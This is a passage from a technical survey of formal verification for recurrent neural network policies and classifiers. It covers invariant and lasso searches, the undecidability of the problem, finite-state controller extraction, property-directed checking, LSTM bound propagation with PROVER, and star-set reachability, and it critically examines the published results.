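The speaker networks do not interact with an environment. For policies that do, Hosseini and Lomuscio introduced a sound method for proving that a requirement always holds, with no time limit. It tests whether the safe set is an invariant. The method collects every action that the policy could take after any history of safe states, then checks that none of these actions leads out of the safe set from any safe state. This discards information about which states lead to which actions. If a policy pushes a cart left near the right edge and right near the left edge, the check also considers a left push at the left edge, so the proof may fail even though the policy would never push left there.

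Hosseini and colleagues keep that connection by tracking pairs (s, h). They search for an invariant from two directions.

The growing search starts with the set I_0 of initial pairs and computes the set I_1 of all their possible successors, then I_2, and so on. If some I_t contains a forbidden state, the requirement is false. If every pair in some I_t is already in an earlier set, the union of the earlier sets is the smallest invariant. For the rotating network, I_1 is the starting square turned by 45 degrees and I_2 is the starting square again, so the search ends after two steps.

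Many systems never return to old states in this way. For example, if z starts at 0 and z_t = z_(t-1)/2 + 1/2, it takes the values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. It always stays below 1, but every step produces a new value, so the growing search never ends.

The shrinking search begins with the set M_0 of all conceivable pairs and computes the set M_t of pairs that are possible t steps after starting anywhere. Each set lies inside the previous one. Once M_t contains no forbidden state, every trajectory is safe from step t onwards, and the growing sets can be used to check the earlier steps. If z can start anywhere in [0, 10], M_t is the interval from 1 − 2^(−t) to 1 + 9 · 2^(−t). Seven steps are enough to prove that a trajectory starting at 0 always satisfies z ≤ 1.1. The search never proves z ≤ 1, although [0, 1] is an invariant. For the rotating network, the sets never shrink, because rotation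 maps the whole plane onto itself.

The published pseudocode tests for forbidden states only from step 1, so an implementation has to check the initial states separately. The growing search also needs a harder kind of calculation than a fixed horizon does, where the solver only looks for one bad trajectory. To show that I_t adds nothing new, the solver must show that for every pair in I_t, some shorter trajectory reaches the same pair.

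Both searches can use interval bounds instead of the exact MILP encoding, but a forbidden state in I_t then means "unknown" and not "false".

### Refuting "eventually" with a loop

A single trajectory that avoids the goal forever refutes an "eventually" requirement. A lasso describes such a trajectory in finitely many steps. It avoids the goal and returns to a pair (s, h) that it has already visited. From there, the environment can repeat its earlier choices, so the trajectory can loop forever. The hidden state h must also recur, because a pendulum that returns to the same angle and speed may receive a different push if the policy's memory has changed.

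Hosseini and colleagues search for lassos by computing the sets of pairs that trajectories can reach without meeting the goal. Their pseudocode reports a loop whenever the sets for two different times overlap, which is wrong if there are several initial states. Suppose a robot starts anywhere between positions 0 and 1, moves 0.5 forward at each step and has to reach position 2. After one step it is between 0.5 and 1.5, which overlaps with the starting interval, so the pseudocode reports that the requirement fails, even though every run reaches the goal within four steps. A correct search has to require that a single trajectory visits the same pair twice, which a MILP can express by setting two of the trajectory's states equal. Interval bounds cannot show this, because over-approximated sets can contain pairs that no trajectory visits.

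The table shows what each method can establish when it succeeds.

| Requirement | Check up to a fixed horizon | Lasso | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always" | can refute | cannot help | can prove |
| "eventually" | can prove | can refute | can refute |
| "until" | can prove or refute | can refute | can refute |

An invariant refutes an "eventually" requirement by proving that no trajectory ever reaches the goal. This is more than necessary, since one trajectory that never reaches it would be enough. An "until" requirement fails for the same reasons, because its second condition must eventually come true.

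### Cart Pole

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant searches on Cart Pole, a simulation in which a policy balances a hinged pole by pushing a cart left or right. The policy sees the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not the speed of either. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. It must always stay within 1 unit of the centre, and the pole's tilt must never exceed ε, though the printed formula limits the tilt in only one direction. As with the lunar lander, the proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the simulator.

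The searches went up to depth 9, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, that the policy with 16 units violates all four limits, and that the policy with 32 units is harder to verify. The table lists the results in the published column order.

| Policy | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
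|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | violated at depth 2, 2.7 s | violated at depth 1, 2.3 s | violated at depth 1, 2.0 s | violated at depth 1, 2.3 s |
| 32 units | proved by growing, depth 3, 41.3 s | timeout | ended at depth 8 without an invariant, 7,571.2 s | timeout |
| 2 × 16 units | proved by shrinking, depth 1, 9.8 s | proved by shrinking, depth 1, 5.3 s | proved by shrinking, depth 1, 9.3 s | proved by growing, depth 2, 11.7 s |

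These figures are inconsistent. A tilt that exceeds a loose limit also exceeds every tighter one, so the 16-unit policy's violation of π/30 at depth 1 should also have appeared at depth 1 for π/40. For the 32-unit policy, a proof for π/40 would also cover looser limits such as π/20, but the search for π/20 stopped at depth 8 without an invariant, which the published algorithm does only when it finds a violation.

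Reversing the order of the columns would make the rows for 16 and 2 × 16 units consistent, but not the row for 32 units. The growing sets do not depend on the limit ε, so if they stop producing new states at depth 3 for one limit, they do so for every limit, and no violation can first appear at depth 8.

The shrinking proofs at depth 1 are also puzzling. According to the pseudocode, the search can succeed at depth 1 only if every possible state meets the requirement, but the stated range of positions extends to 4.8 units from the centre. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that this policy balances the pole forever, though it does show how the method would certify a policy for unlimited time.

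### Pendulum

In the Pendulum experiment, the policy sees the position of the pendulum's free end and applies a torque. It has to meet an "eventually" requirement, which is to bring the free end from an uncertain starting position to a height of at least 1 − ε at some point, where 1 is fully upright. A policy that swings the pendulum up once and then lets it fall meets this requirement.

The tool searched for a proof within a fixed horizon and for a lasso, up to depth 20. Interval bounds alone settled none of the cases. The table gives the running times in seconds, with the depth in brackets.

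| Policy | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 60 (15) | 32 (13) | 86 (19) | 183 (20) |
| 20 units | 2,156 (19) | 6,903 (20) | 5,314 (20) | 6,012 (20) |
| 2 × 10 units | 8,626 (18) | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Hosseini and colleagues judge the 10-unit policy to be the worst of the three. It was also the fastest to analyse. Runs for the 20-unit policy took 33 to 216 times as long, partly because some of them searched deeper. The two-layer policy has the same number of units as the 20-unit one, but the tool timed out on three of its four targets.

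The depths raise the same kind of doubt as the Cart Pole figures. For the 10-unit policy, the search for ε = 0.10 stopped at depth 13. If it found a proof, that proof also covers the easier target of 0.15, so the search for 0.15 should not have needed depth 15. If it found a lasso, that lasso also refutes the harder targets of 0.05 and 0.01, so those searches should not have needed depths 19 and 20.

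### Why no method can always answer

Hosseini and colleagues prove that LTL verification without a time limit is undecidable for the piecewise-linear closed loops they consider. So no search can settle every case, though better searches can settle more of them.

The underlying reason is that these systems can run arbitrary computer programs. One way to see this uses a counter machine, a simple program with two counters that it can increase by 1, decrease by 1 and compare with 0. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they ever halt. A recurrent ReLU policy can simulate one in its hidden state:

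- A hidden unit stores the count n as v = 2^(−n). Halving v adds 1 to the count, and doubling v subtracts 1.
- ReLU(2v − 1) tests for zero. It equals 1 if n = 0, and it equals 0 otherwise because v is then at most 1/2.
- ReLU(v + s − 1) equals v if a switch s is 1, and 0 if the switch is 0. With such switches, the network applies only the instruction whose turn it is.

If the policy takes a special action when the machine halts, "the policy never takes that action" is true exactly when the machine runs forever. A verifier that could always correctly determine whether this statement is true would solve the halting problem.

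Hosseini and colleagues give their own proof in the full version of their paper. The problem is also undecidable for agents without memory, as Akintunde and colleagues had proved, because a piecewise-linear environment can itself run the counter machine.

An "always" requirement is hard to decide only when it is true. If it is false, some trajectory violates it after finitely many steps, and exact checks of horizons 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find that trajectory. If a sound tool could prove every true "always" requirement, running it alongside these checks would always produce an answer, which the theorem rules out. Every sound automatic tool must therefore fail on some policies that are safe forever.

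The argument depends on exact arithmetic, since 2^(−n) needs more digits as n grows. A policy that runs in floating-point arithmetic has only finitely many hidden states. If its environment is finite too, a program could in principle explore every combination of hidden state and environment state. But the lunar lander policy stores 64 numbers, which at 32 bits each have up to 2^2048 possible combinations.

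## Extracting a finite controller from a recurrent policy and checking it

A recurrent policy's hidden state can take a huge number of values, but the policy may need only a few of them to do its task. A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory takes finitely many values, called nodes. It can be written as a table that gives the probability of each action and the next node for each combination of node and observation. If the environment is also finite, there are often few enough combinations of node and environment state for a program to analyse them all.

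In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extracted such controllers from trained LSTM policies and verified the controllers. Their journal article *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extended the method. The environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a finite model that gives the probability of each next state after each action and the observation the agent receives in each state. A typical requirement bounds the probability that an LTL formula holds, for example that the agent reaches a critical state with probability at most 0.1.

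### From hidden states to a table

The extraction technique comes from Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, who wanted to explain recurrent policies, not verify them. As Carr and colleagues use it, it has four steps:

1. They insert a small extra network, the quantised bottleneck, between the policy's recurrent layer and its output layer. Its encoder compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1. Its decoder turns this code back into an approximate hidden state.
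2. They run the modified policy in a simulation of the environment. At each step they record the current code, the action, the next observation and the next code.
3. Every code in these records becomes a memory node. If node n, action a and observation z led to node n′, the controller's memory update is δ(n, a, z) = n′.
4. For each node n and observation z, the policy's output layer supplies the controller's action probabilities, α(n, z).

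Rounding discards information, so *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes training the rounded policy further to imitate the original. Two different hidden states can still share a code, and the same action and observation can lead from that code to different next codes on different runs. Random memory updates could represent this, but Carr and colleagues kept the updates deterministic because they judged that the benefit didn't justify the extra sampling.

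A bottleneck of B units with three levels each allows 3^B codes, which is 6,561 for 8 units and about 3.4 × 10³⁰ for 64, though few of these may actually occur. Koul and colleagues obtained a perfect policy for the game Pong with 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations, and the controllers that Carr and colleagues listed in 2020 have 2 to 16 nodes. The journal article uses the same symbol for the number of units and the limit on nodes, so it is unclear how many codes the bottleneck allowed in each experiment.

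### One chain for controller and environment

A controller leaves no choices open, so the closed loop becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Its states are pairs (s, n) of an environment state and a memory node. The probability of moving from (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

Σ_a α(a | n, O(s)) · T(s′ | s, a)

where O(s) is the observation in state s, T gives the environment's transition probabilities, and the sum covers the actions a for which δ(n, a, O(s′)) = n′. A probabilistic model checker such as Storm or PRISM then finds the probability that the chain satisfies the requirement by solving a system of linear equations. Apart from numerical error, the result is exact.

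Suppose a robot enters a corridor and sees a lamp flash on the left or on the right, each with probability 1/2. The corridor ends at a junction with an exit on the side of the lamp and a pit on the other side. After the flash, the robot sees only walls. Each attempt to drive on takes it to the junction with probability 0.7, leaves it where it is with probability 0.2 (its wheels slip), and breaks it with probability 0.1. The robot must reach the exit with probability at least 0.8.

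A controller with two nodes can do this. It switches to node 0 if the lamp flashes on the left and to node 1 if it flashes on the right, keeps its node in the corridor, and turns left at the junction in node 0 and right in node 1. Let x be the probability of reaching the exit from the corridor with the correct node. Then

x = 0.7 · 1 + 0.2 · x + 0.1 · 0

so x = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and the requirement holds. The equation covers any number of slips, so the proof needs no horizon. A controller with one node cannot record the lamp. Whatever it does at the junction, it turns the right way half the time and reaches the exit with probability 0.4375.

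### When the check fails

For every pair (s, n), the model checker computes the probability that the requirement holds from that pair. Carr and colleagues call a pair critical if this probability is too low, and they look at what the controller does at the critical pairs. They use the entropy, −Σ_a μ(a) log_k μ(a), to measure how evenly the action probabilities are spread, where μ(a) is the probability of action a and k is the number of actions. The entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely.

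If the average entropy over the critical pairs exceeds a threshold (0.5 in their example), they conclude that the network had too little training data for these situations, and they retrain it. The new training sequences start in critical states and are generated by a policy with access to the full state, after a linear program has adjusted the policy's choices to favour non-critical states. If the average entropy is below the threshold, they conclude that the controller has too few nodes to reproduce the network's decisions, so they enlarge the bottleneck and extract a new controller.

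This rule is a heuristic and can suggest the wrong fix. In the corridor example, a one-node controller might turn left or right with equal probability because its single node merges the two lamp signals. With three actions (drive on, left, right), the entropy at the junction is log₃ 2 ≈ 0.63. Under the rule, this value suggests retraining, but only more memory can help. The measurements in the journal article are consistent with this concern, since controllers with more nodes had lower entropy once the training set was large.

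No rule could guarantee success, because it is undecidable whether a POMDP has any policy that meets such a requirement. The loop therefore needs a cap on the number of rounds, and in the experiments it always ran for ten.

### Results against other planners

In Navigation, the main test, an agent moves on a square grid with fixed obstacles and one randomly moving obstacle. The agent sees only its surroundings and must reach a goal without a collision. In Slippery Delivery, the agent must keep returning to two places forever without hitting an obstacle, and its moves sometimes go sideways. The table compares extraction with PRISM-POMDP, a planner that computes near-optimal policies directly. Each entry gives the probability of satisfying the requirement and the run time. The limits were 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds.

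| Task | States | PRISM-POMDP | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93, 1,035 s | 0.92, 160 s |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95, 312 s |
| Navigation, 10 × 10 | 49,060 | out of memory | 0.85, 2,561 s |
| Navigation, 20 × 20 | 798,040 | out of memory | 0.98, 8,173 s |
| Navigation, 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97, 61,350 s |
| Slippery, 4 × 4 | 460 | 0.90, 5 s | 0.80, 180 s |
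| Slippery, 5 × 5 | 730 | 0.93, 83 s | 0.89, 213 s |
| Slippery, 20 × 20 | 11,980 | out of memory | 0.99, 2,385 s |

Extraction handled far larger models than the planner did, though it timed out on a 40 × 40 grid. The headline figure of millions of states depends on how one counts them. The journal article also gives c⁴ as the number of states in a c × c Navigation grid, or 810,000 for the 30 × 30 grid. For the 10 × 10 grid, the 2020 paper lists a probability of 0.90 with the same run time to the hundredth of a second, so one of the two values is probably a mistake.

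Verification was fast. On the 5 × 5 Navigation grid, it took 2 of the total 312 seconds, while training took 206 and extraction took 80. Controller quality usually stopped improving at 6 to 8 nodes.

On small problems, conventional planners were often faster and better. Some gaps in Carr and colleagues' 2020 results table are larger than the 2% from the optimum that they describe. In a 23-state maze, the extracted controller needed 13.29 steps on average, compared with 12.04 for the planner SolvePOMDP, and on a 5 × 5 grid, 5.91 compared with 5.42. The method did worst on RockSample, where a rover can inspect rocks before deciding whether to drill them. The training sequences came from a heuristic that never inspects anything because it assumes the full state will soon be visible. Carr and colleagues had to force inspections into the data, and on the 801-state version the controller still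 earned a reward of only 15.00, compared with 19.23 for the planner.

### Larger models and transformers

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) replaced the heuristic with reinforcement learning and changed the bottleneck. They argue that rounding each unit separately makes the number of codes grow exponentially with the number of units, and that the usual way of training through rounding gives biased gradients. Their version selects one of N nodes at each step, so the user sets N directly. They also tested Alergia, an older algorithm that merges histories if the policy's recorded behaviour after them does not differ significantly.

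The table shows results for the new bottleneck with three nodes. The network's values are averages over simulated runs, while the controller's come from the model checker. Saynt, a leading planner, had 30 minutes per model. Higher values are better in every row, and the last three rows are probabilities of reaching a target.

| Model | States | Network (simulated) | Controller (verified) | Saynt (verified) |
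|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The controllers performed nearly as well as the networks, though the gap was wider in some tests where one controller had to work across thousands of variants of an environment. In one of these tests, a surrogate network with continuous memory matched the original policy, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the loss to the controller's limited number of nodes. They could not get Carr and colleagues' method to run, so they did not compare the two methods directly.

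A transformer policy has no hidden state to round. If it sees only the last k steps, it is already a finite-state controller with one node for each possible window, but with 7 observations and 4 actions, a ten-step window gives an impractical 28¹⁰ nodes, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that any transformer running in floating-point arithmetic, without its final softmax, has an automaton that matches it bit for bit. This automaton is of a special kind, not a finite-state controller, and for a transformer of width 64 with 16-bit numbers it has more than 2¹⁰²⁴ states.

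A smaller automaton can only approximate a transformer, unless the transformer is a program by construction. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from 2024 that treated text-generating transformers as black boxes and approximated them with finite automata. The two extraction methods of Hudák and colleagues also need only a policy's inputs and outputs, so they should in principle work on a transformer policy, but their experiments used LSTMs.

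### Letting the property guide the extraction

Carr and colleagues extract a controller and then check the requirement. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, interleave the two steps and use the network itself to confirm any violation. Their networks read a word, meaning a finite sequence of symbols, and accept or reject it, so they are not policies. The specification is an automaton that describes which words the network may accept.

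The method builds on L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton by testing how a system classifies chosen words. It repeats the following steps:

1. L* runs the network on a series of words and proposes an automaton H that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. A model checker determines whether H accepts any forbidden word.
3. If it does, the tool runs the network on that word. If the network also accepts it, the tool has found a real mistake and stops. Otherwise H was wrong, and L* uses the word to correct it.
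4. If H accepts no forbidden word, the tool draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. Such a word also goes back to L*. If there is none, the tool reports that the property holds.

A reported violation is therefore certain, but a reported success means only that, with confidence 1 − γ, a randomly drawn word has a probability below ε of being one that the network wrongly accepts. If the probability of drawing a word that the network accepts and H rejects were at least ε, N independent samples would all miss such words with probability at most (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN). After n earlier tests, the tool draws (1/ε)(ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2) words, which lowers this bound to γ/2^(n+1), so the error probabilities add up to at most γ over all tests. With ε = γ = 0.0005, as in the experiments, the first test needs about 16,600 words.

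The guarantee depends on how the tool draws its words. By default, each symbol is equally likely at every position. With five symbols, any particular word of length ten has a probability below one in 9.7 million, so the test can easily miss a mistake on that word. If the network often receives such words in use, the guarantee is little help in predicting how often it will fail.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate 30 random automata with up to 30 states and checked 138 specifications. They compared their method with plain random sampling and with extracting a full automaton before checking it. The time limit was ten minutes.

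| Method | Mistakes found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of words tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Interleaving was much faster than extracting first, and its final automata were smaller, averaging 26 states rather than 319. But random sampling found more mistakes, so in at least 13 cases the property-directed tool either ran out of time or passed a network with a real mistake, which its guarantee allows if the mistake is rare enough.

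The automaton is useful for diagnosis because a loop in it can reveal a whole family of related mistakes from a single one. One network wrongly accepted the word a b c e e, and also accepted every version in which the block a b c e appeared between 1 and 100 times. Of the 109 counterexamples, 81 generalised in a similar way. The method also found mistakes in all seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, taking 0.41 seconds on average and producing counterexamples only two symbols long.

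### Does the proof cover the network?

Khmelnitsky and colleagues test the original network. Carr and colleagues prove properties only of the extracted controller, and they acknowledge that its guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network.

In the corridor example, extraction can miss a rare failure. Suppose the network's record of the lamp fades with every slip, and after five slips in a row the network always turns left. Five slips in a row have a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so a thousand simulated runs have a 73% chance of containing none. Extraction could then produce the two-node controller, which never loses the record of the lamp. The model checker would correctly prove that this controller never enters the pit. But the network would enter it about once in 7,000 runs, when the lamp is on the right and the robot slips at least five times before reaching the junction.

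One option is to deploy the controller and discard the network, so that the proof applies to the system in use. The controller also needs little computation, since each step is a table lookup. Finite memory does not rule out good policies either. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, prove that if any policy for a POMDP stays safe forever with a probability above some threshold, then so does some finite-state controller. Their method needs no network. It uses L* to learn a controller from the choices of a planner that works out one action at a time, then verifies the controller with a model checker. In a task that requires moving right 50 times and then down, it found a verified controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds. On random 20 × 20 grids, however, it never found a controller that was safe with a probability above 0.5, while a rival tool found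 one in four of the five cases.

Chakraborty and colleagues also write that extraction from recurrent policies gives no formal guarantees. That is true of the networks, but the controllers that Carr and colleagues check do have such guarantees.

The deployed controller may perform worse than the network, as it did in the tests with many variants of an environment, and it needs a finite set of observations. A policy that reads camera images would need a second bottleneck to turn its inputs into a finite set of codes. That bottleneck would have to be deployed with the controller, and the environment model would have to give the probability of each code. If the network stays in use for these reasons, extending the proof to it requires a bound on how far the two policies can diverge.

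Such a bound can be derived by running the controller in the environment model while feeding the same observations and actions to the network. If both policies are deterministic, let D be the probability that they ever choose different actions. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so their probabilities of satisfying any requirement differ by at most D. In the corridor, D is 0.00014, exactly the network's probability of entering the pit. If the policies choose actions at random and their action probabilities differ by at most ε at every step (in total variation, the largest difference for any set of actions), the bound over T steps is Tε. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 after 100 steps and reaches 1 after 1,000, where it no longer limits the difference. A proof for unlimited time would therefore transfer in this way only if ε were 0.

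Simulation can estimate D. If 10,000 complete runs contain no disagreement, D is below 0.00046 with 99% confidence. But the model checker's proof then gives only a statistical guarantee about the network, which cannot rule out any behavior entirely.

A proof for the network itself would need a set H_n of hidden states for each node n. The initial hidden state must lie in the initial node's set. For every hidden state in H_n and every observation, the network's action probabilities must be within ε of the controller's, and its next hidden state must lie in the set for the controller's next node. Such sets form an inductive invariant, which a verifier could check one step at a time. For a Navigation controller with 8 nodes, 256 observations and 4 actions, this would take at most 8 × 256 × 4 = 8,192 one-step checks, each covering a whole set of LSTM hidden states. Carr and colleagues do not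 attempt this, and they give no other bound on the difference between the controller and the network.

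## Computing reachable sets of recurrent networks: speech classifiers and closed-loop systems

A tool can also compute sets of hidden states for the network itself, without extracting a controller. It starts with the permitted inputs at step 1 and computes a set H_1 that contains every hidden state they can produce. It then computes H_2 from H_1 and the permitted inputs at step 2, and so on up to the horizon. The property holds if these sets allow no forbidden output.

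The accuracy of a computed set depends largely on its shape. A box stores no relations between units, so it can widen at every step even when the true set does not, as it did for the rotating network. Other shapes store some of these relations.

### Planes around the gates of an LSTM

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, presented PROVER, a verifier for LSTMs, and applied it to classifiers of spoken words. An LSTM computes each entry of its hidden state as σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid, x is the input to a gate and y is a stored value. Both depend on earlier inputs. Plotted over a rectangle of possible x and y, the product is a curved surface, and PROVER encloses it between two planes:

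A_l x + B_l y + C_l ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A_u x + B_u y + C_u

The planes are linear in x and y, so the tool can substitute them backwards through the layers and time steps until it has a bound in terms of the inputs. The relations between units survive this substitution. To find a lower plane, PROVER proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a range for x and a range for y, which together define the rectangle.
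2. It samples 100 random points in the rectangle. A linear program finds the plane that lies below the surface at all these points and is as close to it as possible on average.
3. Between the sampled points, the plane may still cut through the surface. The tool calculates the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount.

Step 3 makes the bound sound without a search. The largest violation must be at a corner of the rectangle, at a stationary point on an edge, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Setting both derivatives to zero gives a degree-four polynomial equation in σ(x), so there are only a few interior points to check. For the LSTM's other product, σ(x)·y, the difference from a plane has no interior minimum or maximum, so checking the edges and corners is enough.

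For example, let x and y both lie in [−1, 1]. The product σ(x)tanh(y) then lies between −0.557 and 0.557, so interval bounds are 1.11 apart. The planes −0.14x + 0.24y − 0.18 and 0.14x + 0.24y + 0.18 also enclose the surface but are 0.36 apart on average. They can hardly be improved, because a plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners. The surface has a height of −0.557 at (1, −1) and 0.205 at (−1, 1), so no lower plane can be higher than −0.176 at the centre, where this one has a height of −0.18.

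On a rectangle half as wide in each direction, the best planes are about 0.11 apart, so doubling the ranges roughly triples the error. This is one way errors build up over time. A loose bound at one step widens the ranges at the next, and wider ranges give looser planes.

### Choosing planes for the whole network

The plane that fits one gate best is not always the best for the final proof. PROVER therefore computes five lower planes and five upper planes for each product. In each set, one plane uses samples from the whole rectangle, and the other four use samples from the triangles on either side of each diagonal. All the planes are valid over the whole rectangle. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

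Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin between the correct label and a rival. If the bound becomes positive, the tool has proved that the network cannot choose this rival over the correct label, and it moves on to the next rival. As with the adjustable slopes in α,β-CROWN, every choice of weights gives a sound bound. Ryou and colleagues report a small example in which the refinement raises the bound from −0.11 to 0.01. The example only illustrates the procedure, because the lower planes printed for it lie above the surface in part of the stated rectangle.

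### What PROVER certified

Before a speech classifier receives a recording, a preprocessing stage usually cuts it into short frames, computes each frame's energy at different frequencies, and takes logarithms. The permitted changes apply to the raw recording, so PROVER also has to bound the squares and logarithms in this stage, which it does with pairs of straight lines.

Ryou and colleagues measure the size of a change to a recording in decibels, using the ratio of the change's largest sample to the recording's largest sample. This ratio is 1 to 10,000 at −80 dB and about 1 to 32,000 at −90 dB. If the recording uses the full range of 16-bit audio, the largest sample of a −90 dB change is about one rounding step.

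The first classifier recognises spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy. It has two LSTM layers of 32 units and receives an average of 14.7 frames per recording. For each perturbation size, Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on the first 100 recordings that the classifier labelled correctly. Without gradient descent, PROVER certified 86% of them at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. These shares fell to 61% and 20% when intervals replaced linear bounds in the preprocessing stage. At −70 dB, gradient descent roughly doubled the number of recordings certified.

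The second classifier has two layers of 50 units and distinguishes 35 words with 80% accuracy. PROVER certified 75% of the recordings against perturbations of −110 dB and 46% against perturbations of −100 dB. These perturbations are smaller than a rounding step of 16-bit audio and far quieter than ordinary background noise. The certificates therefore provide little information about performance in noisy rooms, although they were the first for LSTM speech classifiers of this kind.

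Another test uses images of handwritten digits to separate the effect of the number of frames from the effect of network size. The network receives each image as a sequence of slices, and every pixel may change by up to 0.01.

| Frames | LSTM layers × units | Certified without gradient descent | Certified with it | Running time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 × 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 2 × 32 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
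| 4 | 3 × 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 1 × 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 1 × 32 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

When PROVER refines its bounds with gradient descent, larger networks take longer to certify, but the success rate doesn't fall. Adding three frames, however, lowers the share of inputs it certifies by 28 percentage points. When Ryou and colleagues allowed changes to only one frame, the largest change PROVER could certify was smaller for early frames than for late ones. They attribute this to approximation errors from the first frame, which pass through every later step. The network may also be more sensitive to changes in early frames. Because the certified radius is only a lower bound on the true radius, it can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

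For changes to the first frame, PROVER took 65 seconds per image without gradient descent and 348 seconds with it. POPQORN, an earlier verifier that runs a slow optimisation for every operation, took 2,160 seconds.

### Later LSTM verifiers

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports higher certified accuracy than PROVER on image, speech and sentiment tasks. Its tool, DeepPrism, minimises the volume between the two planes, which equals the area of the rectangle times the gap at its centre. Many pairs of planes can have the same gap at the centre, so DeepPrism also favours flatter planes.

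Lin and colleagues credit part of the improvement to choosing the upper and lower planes together, but solving for them separately would give equally good planes, because no constraint in their linear program involves both and the objective is a sum of separate terms for each. PROVER also approximately minimises the volume, using random samples, so the preference for flatter planes is the more substantial change.

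General-purpose tools have also overtaken PROVER. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) reports that on the seven-frame digit network, the hardest in PROVER's main experiments, α,β-CROWN did better than PROVER without splitting any ranges, and better still with splitting.

### Star sets

PROVER bounds each unit by planes. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, instead store the set of hidden states as a geometric object, which for ReLU networks can be exact. A star set consists of all points

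c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m, where Cα ≤ d

Here c is the centre, v_1, …, v_m are basis vectors, and the inequalities Cα ≤ d limit the coefficients α. For example, the square from −1 to 1 in each direction has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1.

A linear map with a bias sends this set exactly to another star, with centre Wc + b, basis vectors Wv_1, …, Wv_m and the same inequalities. In the rotating network, the basis vectors turn with the state, so the star stays exact at every step.

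Each new input is represented by a star with its own coefficients. To add this star to the hidden state's star, the tool adds the two centres and keeps both lists of basis vectors and both sets of inequalities. The sum is exact if any permitted input can follow any hidden state, as in a robustness query where each step's input can change independently.

A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative bends the set, so a single star can no longer represent it exactly. The exact method splits the star in two. In one part, it adds the constraint that the unit's input is at least 0 and leaves the points unchanged. In the other, it adds the opposite constraint and sets the unit to 0. With n hidden units and p outputs, this can produce up to 2^(Tn+p) stars after T steps.

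Many of these stars can be redundant. In the small network z_t from the section on unrolling, each step splits on whether x_2 exceeds x_1, and z is 0 in both cases. The published algorithm does not merge equal sets, so after ten steps it would hold 1,024 stars that all describe the single value z = 0.

To avoid splitting, the tool can replace the ReLU with the triangle between its graph and the upper line of the linear relaxation. It introduces a new coefficient for the unit's output, with one inequality for each side of the triangle. The result is a single star, but it may contain unreachable states. Constructing the triangle requires a range for the unit's input. Linear programs give the tightest range the star allows, and simple arithmetic gives a looser one much faster. The user chooses what fraction of the ranges to compute each way.

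### Stars against unrolling and invariants

Tran and colleagues compared their method with the 2019 unrolling tool and with RnnVerify, Jacoby and colleagues' tool for inferring linear bounds on hidden units. They used the speaker-recognition inputs from the RnnVerify tests, again with changes of up to 0.01.

On a small network with one recurrent layer, the exact star method was about ten times as fast as unrolling at 20 steps. Its running time depended heavily on the input. Ten of the 25 inputs needed only one star even at 20 steps. Another needed 3 stars at five steps and 4,181 at 20, and its time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. Two inputs accounted for 87% of the total time at 20 steps.

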